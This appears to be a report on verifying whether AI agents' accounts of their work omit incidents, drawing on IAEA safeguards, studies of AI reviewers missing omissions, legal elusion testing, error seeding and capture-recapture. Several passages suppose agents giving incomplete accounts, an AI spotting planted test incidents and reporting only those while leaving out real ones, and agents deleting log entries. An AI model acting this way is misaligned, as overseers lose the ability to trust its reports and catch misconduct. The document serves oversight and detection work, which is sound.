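
### What the IAEA changed after Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned from a serious failure that an accurate declaration can be incomplete. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA verify that none of it goes into weapons. For about two decades, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, so their work was mostly vouching, which means checking stated claims against evidence.

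Iraq was a party to the treaty. Inspectors visited the declared facilities at its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. These were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and they took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a United Nations commission uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Some of the secret work had gone on in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The inspectors could have measured all the declared material correctly and still missed this work.

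The IAEA's agreements with states already covered all nuclear material, declared or not, so the agency arguably had a duty from the start to look for undeclared material. But it had limited means of doing so. According to a 2002 IAEA booklet, inspectors' routine access had generally extended only to certain "strategic points" in declared facilities. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which a state can accept in addition to its basic agreement.

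A state with an additional protocol has to declare much more. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, among the things it must declare. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site and to other places where nuclear material may be present. They can also collect environmental samples outside declared locations, and traces in those samples can reveal undeclared work. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* puts the notice period at no less than 24 hours for a location the state hasn't declared, and as little as two hours for some inspections of declared facilities.

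Even with this access, inspectors can't search a whole country. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told its board in 1991 that when a state hides its activities, inspectors need some outside information about where to look. He wanted the agency to consider press reports and other governments' intelligence, after examining them critically.

Vouching can sometimes expose an omission when the stated figures have to agree with one another or with a measurement. In North Korea, inconsistencies between the country's first declaration and the agency's own findings raised doubts about what the declaration had left out. Similarly, if an account of agents' work gives a total of 412 emails sent, which the mail server confirms, but describes only 409, then three are missing, though this check isn't possible if the account gives no totals.

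The agency is careful about what it claims. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) says that it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance instead. It also words its conclusions according to what it was able to check. This is how the IAEA reported on 2024 for states with comprehensive agreements:

| States | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|
| 75 with an Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
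| 61 with an Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of undeclared material unfinished |
| 31 without an Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| 15 with an old protocol for small quantities | No conclusion |

The old small-quantities protocol suspends a state's duty to submit an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify that report. The agency therefore draws no conclusion about these states, even though they have little or no known nuclear material.

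Progress towards the full conclusion has been slow. According to the IAEA's 2002 booklet, nine states received it for 2001. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) puts the number for 2025 at 75 again, with evaluation still under way for 63 others. A checker of agents' work could use the same wording and report that the 200 stated claims are correct but that the search for other incidents is unfinished. That would be less reassuring than "verified", but readers would know what had been checked.

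### Patterns made of harmless actions

The search for omissions described so far works only if each omission is an action in the record that a checker would recognise. Some misconduct contains no such action. In the click farm described by Sumers and colleagues, the total was fraudulent although each click was ordinary.

Suppose a company lets its agents look up colleagues' phone numbers but forbids anyone to copy the staff directory. Over a month, 1,000 agents each look up one number and note it in the same shared file, which ends up containing the entire directory. Each lookup was allowed, and an account of the agents' work could list all 1,000 without saying that together the agents copied the directory. A checker who traced any lookup from the record to the account would find it there, so this check would not reveal the omission.

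Random sampling can find the lookups without revealing the pattern they form. If the lookups are among a million actions, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them, and 95% of such samples will contain at least one. The checker will correctly pass each lookup. If the pattern becomes visible only to someone who has seen 20 of the lookups, the checker needs a sample of about 20,000 actions, which takes nearly 1,700 hours to read, and has to remember the early lookups when the later ones turn up.

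The checker can't go through all the possible patterns either. Reading each action once is enough to find single incidents, but a pattern can involve any group of actions. A million actions form about 500 billion pairs and vastly more groups of three or more, and each added action roughly doubles the total number of groups.

A program can reveal omissions with little computation by grouping actions by a shared feature and counting them, but the result depends on the feature. Counting the lookups by agent shows nothing unusual, since each agent made only one, but counting them by the file where the numbers ended up shows an unusual 1,000 in a single file.

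American banks have a rule of this kind for cash. They must report transactions above $10,000, and because some customers split a large sum to stay below the limit, banks must also add up the deposits one person makes in a day. Four deposits of $3,000 in one day therefore trigger a report. If the customer spreads them over four days, each daily total stays below the limit, so the bank has to look for that pattern separately.

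The IAEA also widened its unit of analysis. Before 1991 it assessed each facility separately, but according to its glossary, it has since put more emphasis on the state as a whole. This helps explain why the Additional Protocol covers equipment exports and research that uses no nuclear material. Each can be lawful, but an unusual combination could indicate a weapons programme.

For agents, a checker can state which groupings a program counted and whether any totals looked wrong. Nobody can list all the patterns the account should have mentioned, so the checker can't calculate a figure such as "90% complete" for patterns.

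## How well do AI and human reviewers notice what is missing?

Tracing individual actions from the record to the account can take a person years. A quicker method is to give a reviewer both texts and ask what the account leaves out. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested AI reviewers on similar tasks, with texts far shorter than an agent record. The reviewers were much better at spotting content that should not be there than omissions. They improved when they first listed what the text should contain and then checked each item, but they still missed most omissions.

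### Lines deleted from poems and code

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The tasks averaged about 5,000 tokens, including both versions.

The score was *F1*, which combines two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the lines a model listed that really were missing. Recall (R) is the share of the missing lines that it listed, so it corresponds to completeness. The formula is

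F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 100 lines are missing and a model lists 80 lines, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 75%, its recall 60% and its F1 about 67%. Recall alone would be a poor measure, because a model could reach 100% by copying out the whole original. If a tenth of the lines were missing, copying everything would give a precision of 10% and an F1 of about 18%. The weakest model on the poems, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 4.9%, which is lower than it would have scored by copying everything.

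The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95% on the number sequences and 87% on the poems, but only 31% on the code, where no model got above 40%. Models also tended to do worse on poems and number sequences when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle to find ten omissions in a million actions.

Insertions were far easier to find than deletions. When Fu and colleagues added lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter is conspicuous in a poem or a program. A model could find it without comparing the two versions, which it must do to find a deletion.

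Marking each deletion with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 67% to 83% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%.

These scores are out of date, since the newest models tested are from the first half of 2025. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can find every deletion by comparing the two versions. But that works only if the second text is the first with parts removed, and an account of agents' work is a rewrite in which one sentence may summarize a thousand actions.

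### Words deleted from answer keys

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted both kinds of error in answer keys. Each key listed the words that share a given meaning, taken from WordNet, a lexical database. The reviewer, a language model, saw the definition, an example sentence and one of three versions of the key: the correct one, one with two wrong words added, or one with two correct words deleted. It then named the words it would remove or add. The wrong words were plausible, such as close relatives or opposites of the right answers, so they stood out much less than text from *Harry Potter* does in a poem.

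The first reviewers were three open Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. Each reviewed 240 keys of each version.

| Reviewer | Wrongly included words caught | Deleted words recovered | Wrong removals per correct key | Wrong additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 1.1 | 5.5 |

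The two smaller models caught wrong words six or seven times as often as they recovered deleted ones. They caught some of the wrong words because they readily struck words out. The smallest model struck out about two words from a correct key, which had only three to eight. The largest model recovered more deleted words, but it also proposed five or six unsupported additions to keys that needed none. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms, because WordNet is incomplete.

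Identifying synonyms takes judgement, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with rules that don't. The reviewer saw a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to list every word that fits. It could find an omission just by checking each of the 15 words. This time the reviewer was GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than Qwen2.5, though no longer OpenAI's newest.

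In this test GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrongly included words and recovered 64% of the deleted ones. On the synonym keys, where it had no candidate list, the figures were 86% and 57%. The gap between the two rates was much smaller than for the Qwen models. But GPT-5.1 also edited keys that were already correct. In the 15-word test it removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54%. Chen and colleagues subtract these false-alarm rates from the detection rates, which leaves 30 points for wrongly included words and 9 points for deleted ones. The 95% interval for the 9 points includes zero. On the synonym keys, the result for deleted words is −27 points.

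The subtraction applies a stricter standard to hits than to false alarms. To score a hit, GPT-5.1 had to name a word that Chen and colleagues had deleted, but any addition to a correct key counted as a false alarm. GPT-5.1 could therefore score −27 without finding missing words less often than a random guesser would. The score does mean that a proposed addition was weak evidence that anything was missing, and a person would have had to check each one.

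When a reviewer only deletes things, each round of review can raise a key's accuracy but never restores a missing word.

### What the formal argument covers

Chen and colleagues also give a general argument about review. Suppose the reviewer has a perfect test for whether a word belongs in the key. It can test only the words it thinks of, it doesn't have time to test every word outside the key, and it doesn't know how long the complete key should be.

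A reviewer can expose a wrongly included word with one test, because the word is there in the draft. Suppose instead that the draft leaves out "brook", which may or may not belong in the complete key. Unless the reviewer thinks of testing "brook", every test gives the same result whether or not it belongs. The reviewer therefore can't certify that nothing is missing.

As with the sampling frame, this limit applies to people and simple programs as much as to language models. Chen and colleagues say their argument rules out proving completeness under these conditions, but not finding an omission. For example, a reviewer may well notice that "brook" is missing.

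The argument also doesn't apply when the reviewer can test every candidate. In the 15-word test, at most 13 words were outside the key, so GPT-5.1 could have tested each one, and the argument doesn't explain its errors. The argument doesn't apply to single incidents in an agent record either, if someone can read the whole record.

### Facts left out of clinical notes

Clinical notes are closer to an account of agents' work, because they condense a long exchange into a short text that someone will act on. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A second model, called a judge, usually checks each note against the transcript and flags problems.

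The test set had 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact that the transcript established, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement. The researchers built eight simple judges by varying three choices: whether the prompt asked only about false statements or also about missing ones, whether the answer was a yes or no or a score out of ten, and whether they asked once or eight times.

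One measure was how often a judge scored the flawed version of a note below the clean version, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When two of the eight designs were run on a Gemini model instead of a GPT model, they scored about 0.95 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

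In real use, a judge has no clean version of the same note to compare with. When judging notes one at a time, the best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The yes-or-no judges told to look for omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues also tried other wordings and an automatic prompt optimiser, but none produced a usable detector under the same settings, which did not let the judge reason before answering.

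### List first, then check

What helped was to replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many small ones. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works in four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by how serious it would be to omit them.
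3. A model checks each fact against the note and records whether it is there.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The last step, the rule about critical facts, caught more flawed notes than scoring each note by the share of its facts that are present. One missing fact in 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In a smaller held-out test set, the rule caught 20.6% of the flawed notes with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, while a cut-off on the share caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

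The other successful method was a single prompt produced by the automatic optimiser. It also tells the model to list the facts and check them one by one, although the researchers had not asked the optimiser for this. The prompt worked poorly until they let the model reason before answering. The table compares both methods with the researchers' best handwritten single prompt on the full test set.

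| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 | A score and some text |
| List and check in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |
| List and check as a pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |

The 36.9% comes from a majority vote over three runs. Individual runs caught 39% to 41%, with false-alarm rates between 6% and 10%. The pipeline costs about ten times as much as the single call, or about three times as much if several notes come from one consultation and can share a list of facts. In return, the user learns what to look for. Checking a flag that names a missing allergy takes a moment, whereas checking a low score means rereading the transcript.

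Neither method replaces checking the stated claims. The share of listed facts that the pipeline found in a note was a poor guide to whether the note contained false statements, because a note can include every listed fact and also a fabrication. Both methods also nearly always failed when a note had mentioned a fact twice and only the main mention was removed. Of these 57 cases, one method caught none and the other caught four, although the reader could still find the fact elsewhere in the note.

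Results were worse on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. At the same settings, the pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a known omission and 22% of those that an earlier check had cleared. The single call flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Real notes leave out facts in many places, so a detector tuned on nearly perfect notes flags far too many of them. After the researchers reset the single call's threshold on the real notes, it caught 32% of the notes with a known omission, with 5% false alarms.

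The team carried out the study at Composo, where Fox works, and discloses that it builds evaluation tools commercially. It also designed the pipeline it recommends. Fox, a physician, compared the pipeline with the best simple judge on ten notes where the two disagreed. He sided with the pipeline every time, although he did not know which verdict was which. The team has released its prompts, test notes and most of the judges' answers, so others can check the main figures. No outside clinician has yet confirmed that a doctor would consider the planted omissions failures.

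### Nothing to attend to, or no list?

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism language models use to weigh the tokens in their input by relevance to the next step. Attention can pick out the tokens of a false statement, but a deleted line leaves no tokens to pick out. The gain from marking the gaps fits this explanation, which Fox and colleagues also adopt.

The marking test doesn't settle whether models miss deletions because a gap gives attention nothing to pick out. A marker provides something to pick out, but it also shows where to look and how many lines are missing, which would help any reviewer. Even with the gaps marked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 65% on code. The deleted lines were also still in the original, so a model could have attended to each line there and searched for its match in the copy.

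A simpler explanation is that the reviewer has no list of things that might be missing. It can check a stated claim directly, but to check for an omission it must first think of what could have been left out. This explanation fits the clinical results well. A crude method that listed about 62 facts per consultation and checked each one scored 0.82 on omissions, higher than all eight simple judges. However, it flagged almost every clean note until the researchers reset its threshold.

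But a list isn't enough either. The models in AbsenceBench had the full original, which amounts to a list of every line that could be missing. GPT-5.1 had all 15 words and still edited more than half of the correct keys. Fox and colleagues tested this by adding the pipeline's list of facts to a simple judge's prompt, but still asking for one overall score. The judge's result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The pipeline, which had to give a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. By their estimate, the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

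Much of the difficulty probably comes from asking for one overall judgement, which lets a model answer without going through the candidates. Giving the model room to reason helps because it can check items one at a time. This raised the simple judge's score from 0.57 to 0.67. In a related test by Chen and colleagues, where GPT-5.1 had to list the words that fit a rule, reasoning raised its F1 from 67% to 98%. These results don't show that the attention explanation is wrong, but someone checking an account can use lists and separate verdicts without knowing which explanation is right.

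### Do people have the same weakness?

Fox and colleagues ran no human comparison, but they report a study by Biro and others (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors, so they showed no particular weakness for omissions.

The comparison with AI judges is rough, because the physicians read different texts and had no source document to check them against. Other published rates of human detection range from about 25% to 92%, and the higher ones come from easier tasks.

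People generally show this bias too. Humans and other animals learn a rule more easily when the presence of a feature marks the right answer than when its absence does, which psychologists call the *feature-positive effect*. Training may explain why the physicians did no worse on omissions. A doctor reading a reply about chest pain already expects it to mention certain warning signs. If that is the reason, the result won't carry over to someone reading an account of a million agent actions, who has no expectations about what the agents might have done.

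### From one consultation to a million actions

Listing the important facts is the easy part when a conversation is short and has a familiar purpose. Fox and colleagues found that the AI's lists included 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had written down for the same consultations. They excluded three of the 30 lists because those three failed a quality check. A consultation contains a few dozen facts that matter, and a good note includes nearly all of them.

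An account of agents' work is the opposite case, because it should leave out nearly everything in the record. If a reviewer checked each of the million actions against an account of 200 claims, almost all would be absent, and the ten incidents that should have been included would be hard to pick out. The clinical study by Fox and colleagues shows this problem on a small scale. When the pipeline flagged missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones, detection rose from 25% to 59%, but false alarms rose from 3% to 36%.

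The list therefore has to be a list of incidents, which someone must first define. Without written guidance, two AI models that graded the importance of the same clinical details barely agreed, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. With written criteria, agreement was 0.66, although the two comparisons used different pairs of models and different sets of details. In a companion study of the commercial scribes, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 28% to 96%, depending on how strict the standard was. Many deployments of agents lack the kind of textbooks and professional norms that medicine can draw on.

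A program can make the list when the rule for what belongs on it is exact. Chen and colleagues asked three small Qwen models to write the rule for a word list as a short program instead of listing the words. The programs picked the right words with an F1 score of about 98% or more, while the models' own lists scored 26% to 48%. An AI could write a program that lists every outside email in an agent record, which would catch the omission in the shared-folder example.

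A second AI would have to read the whole record to list the incidents that take judgement to recognise. It should do this before it sees the account, as in the first step of the clinical pipeline, so that the account's selection of incidents can't influence the list. Matching the list against the account is then a small job. At five minutes per incident, a person could check 100 incidents in a little over eight hours.

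## Can omissions be estimated without reading the whole record?

A checker who has no full list of incidents can still estimate how many the account omitted. In the million-action case, the account lists 90 incidents. If it omits m others, its completeness is 90/(90 + m), so the checker needs an estimate of m, or at least an upper limit. Lawyers, software engineers and election auditors have worked on problems like this for decades, and their methods take far less reading than a full search. Each method depends on an assumption, and those that take less reading tend to need stronger assumptions.

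### Sampling what the account left out

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. When there are millions of documents, software ranks them by how relevant they look and lawyers read only those near the top, a process called *technology-assisted review*. To estimate how much it missed, lawyers read a random sample of the unreviewed documents, which they call an *elusion test*. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

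To estimate what an account of agents' work omits, the checker samples the actions that the account does not report as incidents, which make up nearly the whole record. If 3,000 checks find no incident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the rate of omitted incidents, or about 1,000 omissions. The account's completeness could then be as low as 90/1,090, or 8%, even though it is actually 90%.

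The best single estimate is no more useful, because no possible sample puts it near the actual completeness of 90%. A sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing none of the ten omissions, which gives an estimated completeness of 100%. If the sample contains one omission, scaling up gives 333 omissions and a completeness of 21%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample can give a misleading impression of perfect recall, so people who evaluate their own searches have a reason to keep the sample small. In his example, a search has found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. The evaluator samples 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 documents that were not retrieved. Over repeated samples, the recall estimates average 31%, and about one sample in twenty would contain no missed relevant documents and put recall at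 100%.

The test works better in lawsuits because relevant documents are fairly common there. Lewis and colleagues describe a share of 1% to 3% as typical or even low, whereas incidents make up 0.01% of the million actions. To show that completeness is at least 80%, the checker would have to rule out 23 omissions, which takes about 122,000 clean checks, or five years of work. A sample of that size would usually contain at least one of the ten real omissions, so it wouldn't be clean.

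Lawyers use much smaller samples. According to the law firm Sidley, a court-appointed special master called elusion testing "a standard quality assurance practice" and gave a typical sample size of 1,000 to 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the popularity of 2,399-document samples to the size needed to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. That margin applies to elusion, not recall, and 2% of a million actions is 20,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that stating sample sizes this way makes recall estimates look more precise than they are.

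Repeating the test until it passes makes the result even less reliable. Lewis and colleagues describe reviewers who draw a sample, feed any relevant documents they find back into the software, resume the review and test again later. This makes the review more likely to stop because of a sample that happens to miss the remaining relevant documents. If an account omitted 1,000 incidents, one test of 3,000 actions would have a 5% chance of finding none of them, but with ten such tests, the chance that at least one would find none is 40%.

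### What the test proves in court

Courts have both ordered elusion tests and rejected them. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) reports that a federal judge in Illinois required one for a keyword search in August 2018. Seven months earlier, another judge in the same district, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert, had set a more demanding standard in the Broiler Chicken antitrust case. His *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) required a sample of 500 documents that the review had marked as relevant, 500 that a person had read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded from reading. A lawyer who knew the case would then read all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing which group a document came from or what the earlier reviewer had decided.

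ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* applies these sample sizes to an invented collection of five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test samples only the documents in the bottom row and assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. It gives a recall estimate of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. The full sample gives a lower estimate, 225,000/605,000, or 37%, because the reviewers had read most of the missing documents and wrongly rejected them.

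The gap can be large in practice too. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, had barristers search 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit. The researchers compared elusion tests of a commercial search tool with an independent reviewer's blind sample from every part of the collection. They could calculate recall both ways for six of the ten groups of requests.

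| Request group | Elusion test, original reviewer | Same elusion sample, independent reviewer | Blind sample of all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The estimates from the original reviewers' elusion tests were 16 to 36 percentage points too high for five groups and 14 points too low for one. In group 9, two people read the same sample and produced estimates of 91% and 40%, so some of the error comes from the readers rather than the choice of documents. O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to abandon the test.

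Some of the critics have an interest in the outcome. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who worked on the Irish study, developed the rival search tool that did better in it. Grossman also wrote the Broiler Chicken protocol as special master. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises plaintiffs, who usually gain from stricter tests.

But a study from outside this group suggests the same thing. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave tested two kinds of review on 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while 24 people working with ranking software found 64%. ACEDS reports that the elusion test had put the human team's recall at 100%, because none of the discarded documents it sampled was relevant. The team had lost relevant documents by reading and rejecting them.

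More recent rulings favour the full sample. In April 2025, a judge in a case about insulin prices ordered Express Scripts to follow the Broiler Chicken method, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). She accepted the company's aim of at least 70% recall without making it binding. The question is still disputed, and a *Joint Status Report* (2026) from July asks another court to decide how the parties should validate their search.

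A percentage alone can't show whether a search was good enough. Gilbert's order says that a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but that the number and nature of the missed documents also matter. Hunton's *Don’t Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* notes that an elusion rate doesn't show whether the missed documents are critical. The order also assumes that the collection is complete, so it doesn't test what this report calls record coverage.

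Lawyers have also disagreed about whether each result still needs to be measured when the method is well tested. Herbert Roitblat, replying to Grossman and Cormack, argued that how a method performs in the laboratory may not be a good indicator of how it performs in a real case. Similarly, a published score for an AI summariser doesn't show that it summarised this month's agent record well.

Someone checking agents can copy two features of the Broiler Chicken protocol. The sample should include actions that the AI read and dismissed, as well as any it never read. The checker should also see reported incidents and unreported actions mixed together, because someone who expects a sample to contain no incidents may miss the ones that are there.

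### Planting known incidents

A method from software testing takes much less work. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills of IBM developed *error seeding* to estimate the number of faults in a program. Someone adds known faults to the program, and testers look for faults without knowing which were planted. The share of planted faults they find is an estimate of the share of original faults they find.

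In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 faults that were already in the program. If they also found 73% of the original faults, the program had 219/0.73 = 300 of them, and 81 remain.

To test an account, the checker adds invented incidents to a copy of the record, has the AI write its account from that copy, and counts how many of the invented incidents the account mentions. An AI that reported only 90% of such incidents would have a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of reporting 29 out of 29. If the AI does report all 29, the checker can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that it reports more than 90% of incidents of that kind. If the AI misses one, the checker needs 45 out of 46 to reach the same conclusion.

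In the running example, where completeness is 90%, the most likely result is about 26 out of 29. This gives an estimate of 90%, with a lower limit of about 75%. Dividing the 90 real incidents in the account by 26/29 gives about 100 in the record, which is the true number. Duran and Wiorkowski worked out proper confidence limits for Mills's method in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (1981).

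Looking for 29 planted incidents in the account takes about two and a half hours, even if the record contains a billion actions. Lewis and colleagues use the same arithmetic with real relevant documents, and calculate that finding 14 out of 14 supports a recall of at least 80.7%. Their method needs a random sample of real documents, however, and if one action in 10,000 is an incident, collecting 29 real incidents at random would take about 290,000 checks, or 12 years. Planting incidents avoids this reading, but relies on the assumption that the AI reports planted incidents as often as real ones.

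Some evidence on this assumption comes from software. Andrews (2005) compared planted faults with real ones in several programs. Faults generated automatically by making standard small changes to the code were about as hard to find as real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to find. If planted incidents are harder to find than real ones, an account looks less complete than it is. For example, if the AI reports only 60% of the planted incidents, the 90 real incidents in its account suggest a total of 150 instead of 100.

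Planted incidents that are too easy are more dangerous. The ten omissions among the 100 real incidents could arise if 80 are crude and the AI reports them all, while 20 are subtle and it reports half. If all the planted incidents are crude, the AI reports all 29 and the estimated number of omissions is zero. The earlier study of clinical notes also gives reason for caution, because detectors tuned on notes with planted errors raised far more alarms on real notes.

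Copying confirmed incidents from other records and changing the names and dates would probably produce more realistic planted incidents than inventing new ones. But this covers only the kinds of incident that somebody has already caught. An AI might recognise a planted incident as a test and report it while leaving out real ones, so the planted entries have to match the rest of the log in timing, style and consequences. For example, a planted command that deletes a file looks odd if another agent opens the same file an hour later.

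The 90% conclusion also applies to only one kind of incident at a time. To draw it separately for emails, passwords, payments and deleted backups, the checker needs to plant 29 incidents of each kind, or 116 in total. To test for the copied staff directory, the checker would have to plant a whole pattern of harmless lookups. The checker must then remove every planted incident from the final account so that nobody investigates something that never happened.

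### Comparing two searches

When two people search the same record separately, the less their lists of incidents overlap, the more incidents both have probably missed. *Capture–recapture* uses the overlap to estimate how many. Biologists use this method to count wild animals by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many animals in the next catch carry a mark.

Let A be the number of incidents that one search finds, B the number that the other finds, and C the number that both find. The estimated total is

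N = A × B / C

Suppose one search finds 60 incidents, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second search found 30 of the first one's 60, so it seems to find half of all incidents. Its 50 incidents would then be half of the total, so the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different incidents, so both missed about 20. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about 15 in either direction.

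*Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) includes this estimate among the common measures for software inspections. The checker has to keep both lists, because the totals of 60 and 50 don't show how many items appear on both. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives the necessary figures as the number found only by one inspector, only by the other, and by both, which here are 30, 20 and 30.

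The account itself can be one of the two searches. If the account lists 90 incidents and includes 45 of the 50 found by a separate search, its estimated completeness is 45/50, or 90%, and the estimated total is 90 × 50 / 45 = 100 incidents. Lewis and colleagues' table for random samples gives a lower limit of 80% for 45 out of 50. Looking up 50 incidents takes a person about four hours, although the search that finds them may take much longer.

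The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that an incident found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is often false, because some incidents are easy for everyone. Suppose 50 of the 100 incidents are easy and 50 are hard:

| | Easy incidents (50) | Hard incidents (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search finds | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Second search finds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
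| Both find | 36 | 3 | 39 |

Within each column the searches are independent, but overall they overlap on 39 incidents instead of 30. The formula therefore gives 60 × 50 / 39, or about 77. The searches found 71 different incidents, so the checker would conclude that about six remain unfound, when the true number is 29. Two AI models trained on similar text may well find the same incidents easy to detect, which would make the estimate too low in the same way.

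Incidents that neither search can recognise have no effect on the estimate. If the record contained another 40 of them, A, B and C would not change and the estimate would still be 77, although the true total would be 140.

The estimate can also be too high. If one search looks mainly at emails and the other mainly at files, they will overlap less than independent searches would. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two searches rarely make the same mistake unless they are alike. If ten of the incidents found only by the first search and ten found only by the second were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 50 × 40 / 30, or about 67, instead of 100. Confirming all 80 finds before calculating the estimate takes under seven hours and is worth the time.

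Software engineers have tested the method on real inspections. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compares the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number and examines how accuracy depends on the number of inspectors. Its researchers say no earlier study of software documents had made this comparison. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. By that standard, two searches of an agent record are too few, though adding AI searches is easier than adding engineers.

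With more than two searches, the checker can use formulas that drop some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how good testers are at finding them. Its system treats successive batches of bug reports from online testers as repeated catches, and uses the estimated total to help decide when to stop testing. In its worked example, six batches contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear only once, and the formula predicts a total of 24. The many bugs seen only once raise the estimate. Even these formulas leave out bugs that no tester could find.

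### Starting from a source the agents cannot edit

All the estimates so far depend on the record. If an agent deleted an entry from its log, no sample or search of that log will find it. The checker can look for missing entries by starting from a record someone else keeps, such as a bank's list of payments, a network provider's log or a file of complaints, and tracing each item forward to the agent's log.

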